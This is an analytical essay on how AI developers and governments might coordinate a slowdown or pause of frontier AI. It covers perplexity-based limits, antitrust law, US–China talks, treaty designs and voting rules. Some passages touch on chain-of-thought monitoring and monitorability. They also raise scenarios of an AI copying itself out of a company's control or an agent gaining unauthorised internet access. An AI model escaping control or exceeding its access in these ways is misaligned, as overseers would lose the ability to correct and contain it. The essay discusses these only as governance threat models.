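In June 2026, Anthropic said that the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily stop frontier development. Felstead quotes its requirements, which include well-resourced laboratories in several countries stopping under the same conditions and confirming that the others have stopped. Anthropic also wants any credible pause to have rules for what triggers it, what ends it and who decides. Alaga and Schuett's scheme provides a trigger and an end, but in the version where developers only promise one another to pause, no independent party decides whether a model has failed. The shared auditor in their third version could make that decision.

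### Industry limits in Amodei's plan

In his September essay, Amodei sets out three steps. The first, placing outside evaluators inside each company, requires no coordination between competitors. In the second, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits. The third would extend coordination to governments such as China's.

Holland & Knight describe the second step as a system of checkpoints. If a model can do something dangerous, such as break into software by itself at a certain success rate, its developer would need evidence of particular safety properties before training it further or deploying it. The companies could also limit the computing power they use for training, restrict how they structure training runs, or limit their use of AI to improve AI.

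A cap on training compute and a capability checkpoint would restrain different developers. The cap affects whoever has the most chips, but a developer with better methods could pass the others without breaking it. The checkpoint affects any developer that reaches the capability, by whatever method. In his second essay, Amodei prefers capability thresholds to compute caps. He wants a qualified government agency to set the thresholds but does not propose any values for them, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*.

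If only companies in democratic countries take part, the time the second step can gain is limited by how far Chinese companies lag behind. Amodei estimates this at 6 to 12 months, even if every American and European company complies. That could be enough time to fix known weaknesses in monitoring and security, but an open-ended wait until researchers understand how to control much more capable systems would require Chinese companies to slow down too.

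By November, Amodei no longer thought that voluntary agreement would be enough, even within one country. Diario TI reports that he argued for making compliance compulsory, as it is in aviation and medicine, because a single company that does not comply could endanger the public. He would apply the law only to frontier companies. In the example, such a law might at first cover only A to D, but it would have to cover E before the nine months ran out.

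### Pachocki's shared thresholds

OpenAI also moved towards a common limit in the autumn. In September, Altman told employees that the company was open to slowing down, possibly with other laboratories, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026). On 22 November, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed a way to do it.

His proposal relies on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next token (a word or part of a word) in text it has not seen. Log-perplexity is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over all the tokens. A lower score means better predictions.

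The table combines OpenAI's scores and milestones, as Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports them, with a conversion that assumes natural logarithms. For example, a model with a log-perplexity of 0.7 is about as uncertain as if it were always choosing between two equally likely tokens.

| Log-perplexity | Equally likely tokens | What OpenAI has seen or expects at this score |
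|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation (GPT-3.5) |
| 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning (GPT-4) |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | More transformative capabilities, as yet unknown |

Pachocki wants developers to agree on a first limit that nobody crosses until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a concrete milestone. One such milestone would be a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of having people or other AI systems check the reasoning that a model writes down. Further limits would follow. He warns that AI-driven research could produce many advances in pretraining in quick succession as soon as 2027, and doubts that progress in monitoring would keep up.

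Suppose A would reach the first limit in three months, B in four, C in five, D in seven and E in 12. If the new monitoring tool were ready in nine months, A would have to wait six months, B five, C four and D two. E would not have to wait. If the tool took 15 months, all five would have to wait.

Because the limit is in the future, developers can sign before they know exactly who will have to wait or for how long. That may make agreement easier than it would be once one company had reached the limit and had a model to sell. Followers also give up little by signing, because the limit may never affect them.

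However, perplexity is hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would seem closer to any fixed limit. Suppose two models each predict a 1,000-byte passage with a total loss of 190, but one splits it into 250 tokens and the other into 325. Their losses per token are 0.76 and 0.58, so only the second would have passed a limit of 0.68, even though both predict the passage equally well.

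Mustafa Suleyman, who heads Microsoft's AI work, suggests dividing the loss by the number of bytes. This would solve the problem, since both models in the example would score 0.27 bits per byte. He adds that companies will need new test texts, because Microsoft needed special permission to use OpenAI's. Microsoft's model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's texts, and this score is directly comparable with OpenAI's because both companies split text the same way.

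Even a perfect comparison would cover only pretraining. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's scores differ little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. Most of the improvement in that period came from later stages of training and from models that reason at length. Developers that obeyed a limit on perplexity could therefore still make their models much more capable. Pachocki allows for this by proposing limits based on "perplexity and other measurements", but the other measurements could be harder to agree on.

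A METR employee, writing in a personal capacity, considers perplexity a much better basis for pacing AI development than compute alone, because developers are learning to get more from the same chips. A compute cap would let that progress continue, but a perplexity limit would cover any of it that improved pretraining. Limiting both perplexity and the results of dangerous-capability tests would probably leave fewer gaps than limiting either alone.

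The proposal does not specify the milestone, how to measure it or who would verify it, as International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) notes. The article lists Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI unit as rivals that would have to accept the same measurements and restrictions. By early December, only Microsoft had joined OpenAI in publishing a score. Anthropic had just sold shares to the public, and thezvi thinks American securities law may have prevented it from publishing similar data before 14 December. The absence of a score from Anthropic is therefore only weak evidence that it objects.

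### Altman and Brockman's limits on superintelligence

On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, extended the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) summarises its two principles. The first would limit how much smarter than people superintelligence becomes, because humans could lose control of even a perfectly aligned system. The second would require developers to show adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold.

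The first threshold would depend on monitorability, meaning how well people can tell what a model is doing and why. Models have become harder to monitor as they have become more capable, so developers might reach the threshold before they know how to meet its conditions. The limits could rise as people became more capable and more confident in safety measures. Altman calls this a high-level idea whose details will matter a lot.

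A limit that lasts for years needs many more participants than a six-month delay. In the example, A to D could maintain the limit for nine months, but after that E would have to join, and so would any new company that became able to reach the limit. Pachocki's first threshold might need only a few leaders if the monitoring tool arrived quickly. A lasting limit on superintelligence would eventually require nearly everyone able to build it to agree, or some means of stopping those who refused.

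OpenAI also complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed similar standards, and that its September pause had a "real competitive cost". If the companies shared scores, each would know how close its rivals were to the limit. But a company that knew a rival was close could speed up, as in the 2013 race model, unless the companies had already agreed to stop at the limit.

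### What the companies have actually signed

The broadest agreement so far is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which 16 companies signed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024. Four more joined later. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. DeepSeek and Moonshot did not sign.

Each company promised to define the level at which a severe risk from its models would become intolerable, and to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in February 2025. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. All the leading American developers made this promise, but each company sets its own threshold, no outside body enforces the promise, and no company has to stop when a competitor's model fails a test.

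Some signatories had not completed even the easiest part, publishing a policy. In March 2025, after the deadline, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counted published policies from 12 of the 20 signatories. Those 12 included all the leading American developers, so the other eight mattered little for a short hold at the frontier, but they would matter more for a hold of a year or longer.

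The content of the frameworks is a larger problem. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) criticizes companies for keeping their triggers internal and treating each hazard separately, with no shared plan for responding when prevention fails. Anthropic has proposed letting a company lower its required safeguards if another developer passes a capability threshold without them. This rule avoids putting a careful company at a disadvantage, but it could let the least careful developer lower the standard for everyone. Companies can also rewrite their frameworks, as Anthropic did when it removed its commitment to slow down or stop even if no other developer did.

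A newer agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, covers a smaller group. President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it on 29 September 2026 (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*). The companies agreed to internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, although Trump called it "morally binding".

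All five of the largest frontier developers took part in the accord, so its membership is nearly right for a pause of a few months, but they did not agree to slow down. Altman hopes to build on the accord because, he says, the laboratories also promised to establish standards and best practices for safety. He suggests that a discussion of perplexity could help with that work. The companies would still have to agree separately to any limit, and Nvidia, which sells chips to the others, could lose sales under one.

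### Is a partial agreement worth having?

Mengesha argues that coordination should be judged by whether it improves on the present situation, not by whether it guarantees success. Greater openness and shared preparation can be better than uncoordinated responses even if some actors refuse to take part. The paper is conceptual and does not test this view.

One proposal is a public registry of emergency plans. A public authority would publish scenarios, such as an AI model that copies itself out of a company's control but can't improve itself. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would trigger action, what they would do and what resources they would commit. The authority could then find gaps and conflicts before a crisis. Companies that filed good plans might get lighter regulation or access to public computing power,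 and those that failed to act on their own triggers could forfeit a bond.

Partial participation helps such a registry because each plan is useful to the other developers. If four of the five developers filed plans, the fifth could still cause an accident, but the others would know how to respond. Partial participation helps a slowdown less reliably. In the example, C's participation gains two more months if A and B have already agreed, but nothing if B has refused. An organiser should therefore recruit the developers nearest the frontier first, even if more distant ones are easier to persuade.

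Mengesha also expects companies to resist costly measures unless they consider the rules fair, technically justified and consistent between competitors. A common capability limit might be more consistent than a freeze that locks in the present ranking, although the leader would give up more.

### Could an agreement to slow down break competition law?

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust statute, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits for competition against the harms. A few kinds, such as price fixing, are illegal *per se*, which means courts condemn them without considering any justification.

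Agreements to restrict output usually belong to the second group, because competitors that produce less can charge more. If all car makers agreed to delay new models for a year, customers would have fewer choices and the companies would save money on development. An agreement among AI developers to stop training or releasing models has the same form, even if their motive is safety.

The legal risk varies between the four versions of coordinated pausing. Felstead sees little danger when each developer decides alone whether to pause under public pressure, because there is no agreement. A formal promise to pause is much riskier. Separate contracts with a shared auditor are easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. A law requiring developers to stop would largely remove the risk, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy.

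Felstead also identifies a conflict between making a pause effective and making it legal. Commitments, notifications, checks and penalties help keep developers from cheating, but they are also good evidence in court of an agreement between the companies and its terms.

Courts may not accept safety as a defence. An association of engineers banned competitive bidding among its members, arguing that competition on price would lead to dangerous work. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act is based on the assumption that competition is beneficial. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic to AI developers, since a catastrophe would harm many people who had never bought anything from them. But litigation to settle the question could take years. Private plaintiffs can claim three times their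 losses, and state attorneys general can sue even if the federal government chooses not to.

Existing law protects some cooperation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason. If the companies notify the government, the act also limits damages to the actual loss instead of triple that amount. It could help companies that jointly study alignment or develop safety standards, but it generally does not cover promises to restrict each member's other research, which a slowdown requires. Holland & Knight call the act's protection partial and think a court would view an agreement to fund safety research, with each company setting its own timetable, very differently from a promise to slow down together.

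Official clearance could reduce the uncertainty but not remove it. Companies can ask the Department of Justice for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. A favourable letter would make a federal case unlikely but would not bind private plaintiffs or the states. The department and the Federal Trade Commission have also opened an inquiry into guidance on collaboration between competitors. Felstead wants new guidelines to explain when a pause would fall under the rule of reason. Only Congress could provide a full exemption, which he considers unlikely in the near term.

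Companies could use an exemption to delay expensive products, agree on prices or keep out smaller rivals while claiming to protect the public. Felstead therefore supports a narrow mechanism for safety, not a general exemption. NDTV Profit's *A 90-Day Wait Before AI Can Build Better AI?* reports that Amodei also asks for limited exemptions. A narrow exemption could specify the capability threshold and the test for resuming work, while leaving companies to compete below the threshold.

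Altman thinks companies need not wait for an exemption. Recent events partly support him, since OpenAI and Microsoft each published their perplexity scores without having to promise to slow down. Each developer could also announce a limit for itself and invite others to do the same. This carries less legal risk than a contract, but courts can still infer an agreement from public invitations followed by matching conduct. It is also a weaker restraint, because a developer that stops at a log-perplexity of 0.7 has no promise from its rivals that they will stop there too.

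## How many governments must agree, and which ones?

A government can make every AI company in its own country slow down, but companies elsewhere can carry on. Amodei hopes a slowdown could gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. He thinks the American lead over China is usually no more than 6 to 12 months. Unless that lead grows, the United States and its allies cannot gain a year or two without China's agreement.

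Amodei's four levels of international agreement are a ban on narrow and dangerous uses, tests before release, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and full pacing or a pause. Each level requires a larger sacrifice than the one before it, but does not always require more governments to comply.

### Dangerous uses and tests before release

Banning the use of AI to make biological weapons requires only a small sacrifice from each government, but many governments must agree. The United States and China could require their developers to build models that refuse to help. *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) cites an evaluation in which the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 refused requests about bioweapons less reliably than American models did. Users can also remove the safeguards from an open-weight model.

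A second barrier is the companies that make DNA and RNA to order. A company that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins, checks the customer, and then fills, delays or rejects the order. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* puts China's share of the world's DNA synthesis providers at about 34 percent.

Suppose every provider outside China screened its orders and no Chinese provider did. Someone who sent a dangerous order to five randomly chosen providers would have an 87 percent chance of reaching at least one that did not screen. If only 5 percent of all providers failed to screen, the chance would still be 23 percent, and someone who knew which ones they were would need only one order. Many large providers already screen voluntarily, so the real gap is smaller. The United States now has a national policy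 on screening, according to thezvi's *AI #196*, but it also needs every other country with a provider that ships abroad to adopt similar rules. ChinaTalk considers such rules realistic because they place little burden on AI developers and neither government has a strong reason to oppose them.

Some bans are useful even if few governments join. In November 2024, the United States and China agreed not to delegate decisions about nuclear weapons to AI, according to The Korea Times. They are only two of the nine nuclear-armed states, but each promise removes one way a war could start by accident, whatever the other seven do.

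Testing before release mainly requires agreement from the governments of countries where companies build frontier models, currently the United States and China. Their companies would bring products to market somewhat more slowly. If a global standards body ran the tests, each government would also have to let outsiders learn something about its country's best models. If a government refuses, other countries can bar its companies' untested products from their markets, but this doesn't protect them if the companies publish the models' weights.

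Both governments have taken steps toward this at home. China has regulated generative AI since 2023, and MacCarthy and Schonander report that in May the Trump administration was considering a compulsory review of new models. Two national systems with similar tests could achieve much of what Amodei wants at this level without a new international body.

### A speed limit or a pause

A speed limit on recursive self-improvement would have to cover every country with enough computing power to automate AI research at scale. Suppose the United States adopted one alone and made companies wait 90 days, the upper end of the range Amodei proposes, before using a new model for research on the next. If a new generation of models normally takes six months and the wait adds three, American companies would work at two thirds of their usual speed. A Chinese developer seven months behind would catch up in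 21 months. The real effect would probably be smaller, because researchers could keep working without the new model during the wait.

If the United States and China both slowed down by a third, the gap in capability would stay the same, but China would need 10.5 months instead of seven to reach the present American level. Amodei considers this a small sacrifice for each side, but it would keep China in second place. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that keeps it permanently second, and that the United States should be ready to threaten throttling to get a mutual deal.

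The threat would work by making China worse off without a deal. If China expects to be seven months behind without an agreement, it has little strategic reason to sign one that fixes the gap at seven months. If it expected American restrictions to widen the gap to 13 months, it would have more reason to sign.

Amodei wants restrictions on chips whether or not China agrees to slow down. In a September essay, he asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). *Who gets to set AI’s speed?*, in the New Indian Express, objects that the essay has three paragraphs on chips and one sentence on sharing incident data with Beijing. The article cites the race model by Roussel and colleagues, in which a follower stops racing when it becomes more afraid of catastrophe, not when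 it has fewer chips.

Both arguments could be right. Restrictions reduce the damage a Chinese refusal would do, but they make refusal more likely if China sees them as an attempt to keep it behind. Offering to relax them in return for restraint avoids some of this problem, because China would gain something by agreeing.

A speed limit on AI development is also harder to define than a limit on missiles. Satellites can count missiles, but The New Indian Express points out that a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks from outside like one where an AI is answering users' questions.

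A full pause requires the same two governments at first, and more the longer it lasts. If China refused, a Chinese developer seven months behind could end an American pause by catching up in seven months. By pausing, both governments would give up the growth and military advantages they expect from better AI. Trump has said he is open to "reasonable" regulation but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute considers the necessary cooperation between companies and governments "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world, according to an Associated Press article in the Los Angeles Times.

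A pause requires the largest sacrifice, but it might initially need only two governments to agree. A ban on biological misuse needs agreement from dozens of governments, though each would give up little.

### Why a few governments could be enough

The supply chain for advanced AI chips has very few alternative suppliers. American companies, above all Nvidia, design most of the chips, and TSMC manufactures most of them in Taiwan. TSMC uses extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Only ASML, a company in the Netherlands, sells these machines. South Korean companies make most of the fast memory the chips need, and Japanese companies supply important chemicals and equipment.

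Cutting off an outsider's supply of the best new chips is close to a best-shot goal, because a refusal at any of these stages can be enough. If the Netherlands stopped exporting the machines to a country, that country could not buy equivalent ones elsewhere. However, the refusal would not affect chips the country already had, and Chinese companies such as Huawei make their own, less advanced AI chips.

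Computing power is also concentrated. According to approximate figures in The Korea Times, the United States has 75 percent of the world's AI compute, China 15 percent, the European Union 5 percent, and all other countries together about 5 percent. Epoch AI estimates that China's total is similar to what OpenAI alone used at the end of 2025. The European Union's compute is divided among many owners. These comparisons are rough, but an error of a few percentage points would not give a third country a large share.

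American companies and their customers also use data centres abroad, so the countries that host those centres could matter too. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* reports that on 16 November the US Commerce Department tightened its export controls to stop Chinese firms from using advanced American chips through data centres in third countries. The United States did this without a treaty with the host countries, so a supplier can sometimes impose a restriction on countries that have never agreed to it.

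### Would the group stay small?

Researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so more countries could reach a given level of capability over time. Suppose training a model at today's frontier takes 10 percent of the world's AI compute, and this requirement falls by two thirds each year while the world's total compute and each country's share stay the same.

| Years from now | Share of world compute needed | Who has enough |
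|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | The United States and China |
| 1 | 3.3% | Also the European Union, if its members pool their compute |
| 2 | 1.1% | Also any other country or group with just over 1 percent |
| 3 | 0.4% | Perhaps a dozen more projects in the rest of the world |

An agreement between two governments to keep AI at today's level would then need to include many governments within about three years. The world's supply of compute is also growing, which would make this happen sooner.

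One reply is that a pause would slow the fall in costs, because the leading companies do much of the research that makes training cheaper. If the requirement fell by only a third each year, the European Union's 5 percent would be enough after about 20 months instead of eight. The signatories could also limit outsiders' supply of new chips, and use the time to build defences that make a late arrival less dangerous.

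These measures only delay the group's growth. An agreement between two governments is therefore most useful if they can achieve something in two or three years, such as developing a reliable way to monitor advanced models, or use that time to bring in the next countries. The calculation is also a reason to act early, since two governments are easier to bring together than twelve.

Published weights are a more urgent problem because they spare other countries the cost of training a model. If an American or Chinese company published the weights of a frontier model, any country with enough chips to run it could use it and train it further. But only governments whose companies can build such a model need to prevent its publication. For now, an agreement between the United States and China would cover nearly all of these companies, but it would have to be in place before the weights were released.

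### Three designs for a treaty

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Rebecca Scholefield, Samuel Martin and Otto Barten, reviews proposals made since 2023 and recommends a conditional AI safety treaty. Development above a compute threshold would require audits of the model and of the developer's information security and governance. An international network of AI safety institutes would oversee the audits and could pause development if it judged the risk unacceptable.

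This treaty needs every country where a developer might cross the threshold, but not the rest. Governments could sign it without first agreeing that a pause was necessary, because the pause would depend on the results of the audits. But they would later have to accept the network's judgement. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes launched in November 2024 with ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, but not China. A network without China could not pause Chinese development, and Beijing would have little reason to let a network pause Chinese companies unless Chinese officials helped to run it.

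Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers superintelligence likely to cause human extinction, drafted a stricter treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) would halt dangerous advances until AI development could proceed safely. A coalition led by the United States and China would limit the size of training runs, track AI chips and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer.

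The ban on research is meant to deal with the falling cost of training. If nobody found more efficient methods, fewer countries would become able to reach the frontier with the compute they have. But the ban also makes the treaty harder to enforce, because studying a new method takes much less equipment than training a frontier model. Scher and colleagues think their plan would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once, but concede that the political will does not yet exist and that new methods of AI development could weaken the plan.

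The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 European states, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The convention requires parties to make their use of AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. States outside Europe can also join. It takes effect once five signatories, including at least three Council members, have ratified it.

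Five small countries could therefore bring the convention into force without either of the leading AI powers. This suits its purpose, because a government can protect its citizens from unfair decisions by AI whether or not China does the same. But the convention would not slow frontier development even if every European country ratified it. It sets no limit on training, excludes national defence and lets parties choose how to deal with private companies. It is closer to the "broad but shallow" treaties Barrett describes, while the MIRI draft is narrow and deep.

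### Could a strong pause be more dangerous than none?

An agreement that could stop AI development would also give somebody a great deal of power. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* warns that many forms of international restraint tend to concentrate power and centralise AI development. It says the risk is particularly relevant when a plan allows safety research to continue and developers to resume later. Somebody has to decide which research is safe and when to approve the next step. If one official project continues while all others stop, the people who run it may control the best AI in the world.

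How much surveillance a pause needs depends on how much computing power someone would need to break it. As long as a frontier model requires an enormous data centre, inspectors can focus on a few buildings. If a few hundred chips eventually became enough, governments might have to watch ordinary companies and universities. The danger of tyranny therefore grows as the pause gets longer, and so does the case for ending it once researchers have met agreed safety conditions.

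Letting the race continue could concentrate power too. "Whoever wins SI wins," Trump told reporters in November. SI is short for "super intelligence", his administration's term for AI. If he is right, a race without rules could leave one government or company in control, with no agreement to limit what it did next. Both dangers would be smaller if rival governments shared the authority to approve new work, although two governments with vetoes might never agree to let work resume.

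The essay also warns that restraint could unwisely give up ground to authoritarian states. This could happen if China stayed out of a pause or cheated on it, but not if China kept an agreement, since Chinese companies would have to slow down too. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei's answer is to protect the American lead with controls on chips and stronger defences against the theft and copying of models.

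The Chinese government might not be less careful. MacCarthy and Schonander cite Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who thinks China is taking AI risks more seriously since an important technical committee published a realistic assessment of weaknesses in Chinese models. But a published assessment does not show what the government would do if it were ahead, and American officials are unlikely to rely on it.

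### Restraint without consent

Governments might also restrain one another by threat. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a situation it calls mutual assured AI malfunction. If a government seemed about to gain overwhelming power through AI, its frightened rivals would sabotage the project before it succeeded. They could begin with spying and covert cyberattacks on training runs, then bomb the data centres if those failed. Knowing this, no government would try to gain such power.

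This form of deterrence would require the United States and China to comply, but not to sign or consent to anything. One rival able to sabotage a project could be enough to restrain it. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this with nuclear deterrence, and think governments can make it more stable by setting out in advance how they would escalate and by building data centres away from cities.

The threat works only if governments can tell when a rival is close to a decisive advantage. During the Cold War, a nuclear launch would have been unmistakable, but AI becomes more capable through many small steps. If nobody outside a data centre can tell training from ordinary use, a rival may notice the danger too late or attack a harmless project. Suppose 5 percent of large training projects are truly dangerous, and a spy agency flags 90 percent of the dangerous projects and 10 percent of the harmless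 ones. Only 32 percent of its alarms would be correct, so a government that attacked after every alarm would usually attack a harmless project.

An attack on a data centre could also start a war between nuclear powers, and a government might continue developing AI if it doubted that its rival would take that risk. Deterrence is aimed at a rival that pulls far ahead, so two countries that advance at the same pace, both with weak safeguards, may never give each other a clear reason to attack.

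These are good reasons not to rely on threats alone, but threats can support an agreement. A government that expects sabotage if it races has less to lose by signing a treaty, and a treaty that specifies which projects are forbidden makes it clearer what would provoke a response.

### Where the US–China dialogue stands

The American and Chinese governments have begun to talk about AI but have not agreed to slow it down. After years of unofficial talks between experts from the two countries, officials met in Geneva in May 2024 and focused on military uses of AI. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the White House announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a separate channel for calming serious incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the dialogue would meet by November. China called the dialogue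 an "important pathway" for advancing AI, according to *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (The Express Tribune, 2026).

InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) points out that the White House announcement did not specify when the incident channel would open, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share. In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the two countries were still establishing the channel. According to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), he also expected them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange concerns Amodei's second level, but it would not oblige either country to test anything.

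Even the incident channel will need more than the consent of two governments. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel as fierce competition tests room*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, says each country would first need a system requiring its major AI companies to report serious incidents. The governments would then have to agree on a threshold for warning each other. He suggests one likely trigger would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. If a company hid such a break-in, its government would not know to warn the other.

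Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". Frudd reports that Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and "moderate regulations for safety purposes". The agreement Bessent described would be a narrow ban at Amodei's first level, but "major military actions" could be read in different ways. In September, the Pentagon had announced a new command to expand its use of AI and drones.

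The Chinese account is more general. In *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), the state newspaper Global Times reports Xi as saying that the two countries should strengthen coordination against the safety risks of AI and ensure that AI always remains under human control. This statement is compatible with what Bessent described but contains no specific military promise. The White House had not yet released its own account of the meeting when CNA published its analysis the next day.

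Neither president has endorsed a worldwide agreement on pacing. According to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026), Trump used the same summit to oppose global rules that he said could constrain AI. Bessent saw no contradiction between talking to China and trying to beat it, since a rule that keeps humans in charge of major military operations has "nothing to do with competition". A pacing agreement would directly affect the competition, which may be why the talks have not gone that far.

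Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may already be close to the most the relationship can support. He said at a Council on Foreign Relations panel, reported by VOA, that China is behind but close enough to believe it can catch up. The chip restrictions Washington announced three days before the Shenzhen meeting have added to the strain, and China's foreign and commerce ministries both opposed them. The two countries' tariff truce runs only until 10 January 2027. Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November, and the economist Guo Shan told CNA that this leaves Trump less room to keep his promises.

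## When can a majority decide for everyone?

A national law binds every company in the country, including those that lobbied against it, whereas a treaty binds only the governments that join it. A goal that requires all five of the largest frontier developers to comply may therefore not require any of them to agree. In the US House of Representatives, 218 of the 435 members can pass a bill, and if the Senate and the president also approve it, all five developers have to obey. If the law limits the speed of development, each developer knows that the others must slow down too, and a large enough penalty removes the incentive to exceed the limit.

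### What a law cannot reach

A government can enforce a law only where it has authority. The United States cannot order a Chinese developer to stop a training run in China. It can make compliance a condition of selling to Americans, but that does not stop the developer from publishing its weights.

Developers can also move abroad to avoid a rule. Suppose the rule costs a developer $400 million a year and moving its research would cost $1 billion. If the rule covers only models trained in the United States, the move pays for itself in two and a half years. If it covers every model sold there, moving saves nothing unless the company also gives up its American customers. But sales are easier to police than research. Inspectors enforcing a limit on using AI to build better AI would have to know what a company did inside a foreign data centre before it sold anything. The United States currently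 has most of the world's AI compute, so a frontier developer would struggle to move quickly.

Even at home, a fine may be too small to make a company comply. The AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill from the summer of 2026, would require large AI companies to be able to shut down a model in a crisis. Its maximum fine is about $20 million a day. In *AI #179 Part 2*, thezvi considers that highly affordable if the alternative is not offering the model at all. A model that earned $100 million a day would still bring in $80 million after the fine. A court order to shut the model down would be harder to ignore.

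Companies can also obey the letter of a law without serving its purpose. thezvi doubts that anyone could define a mandatory risk report that would be hard for a company to game. He points out that Anthropic wrote one safety framework to comply with California's law and keeps another for its own use.

### How large should the majority be?

A simple majority is only one possible voting rule. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock ask which rule a person would choose before knowing what the group will vote on. Their chapter *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions* compares two costs:

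- **External costs** are the losses a person suffers from decisions other people make. They fall as the required share of votes rises, and reach zero under unanimity, because everyone can veto whatever would harm them.
- **Decision-making costs** are the time and effort of reaching agreement. They rise with the required share, and steeply near unanimity. When a group needs only some of its members, it can turn to someone else if one of them demands too much. When it needs everyone, each member can hold out for better terms.

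The best rule is the one with the lowest total loss. Suppose a council of ten is choosing how many members, *k*, must approve a decision that binds all ten. If exactly *k* approve, each member has a (10 − *k*)/10 chance of being outvoted and losing *H*. Suppose each member also loses 60/(11 − *k*) in reaching agreement. Each member's expected total loss is then *H*(10 − *k*)/10 + 60/(11 − *k*).

| Approvals needed | Cost of reaching agreement | Total cost if *H* = 25 | Total cost if *H* = 80 | Total cost if *H* = 150 |
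|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 22.5 | 50 | 85 |
| 6 | 12 | **22** | 44 | 72 |
| 7 | 15 | 22.5 | 39 | 60 |
| 8 | 20 | 25 | **36** | 50 |
| 9 | 30 | 32.5 | 38 | **45** |
| 10 | 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

The best rule rises from a simple majority of six to a near-unanimous nine as the harm grows from 25 to 150, and unanimity is best only if the harm is above 300. If reaching agreement cost nothing, however, unanimity would always be best. A later chapter, *The Costs of Decision-Making*, treats the costs of reaching agreement as the only rational economic justification for accepting less than unanimity. Buchanan and Tullock see nothing special about a simple majority. When the harm is 25, requiring five or seven approvals costs only 0.5 more than requiring six.

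The group could also choose to make no collective decisions. Suppose each member would lose 40 if it did, while a member who was outvoted would lose 80. Requiring seven, eight or nine approvals would then be better than making no collective decisions, but requiring six or ten would be worse. If making no collective decisions risked a catastrophe in which each member lost 100, every rule in the table would be an improvement. People who think AI is very dangerous therefore have reason to accept almost any workable voting rule.

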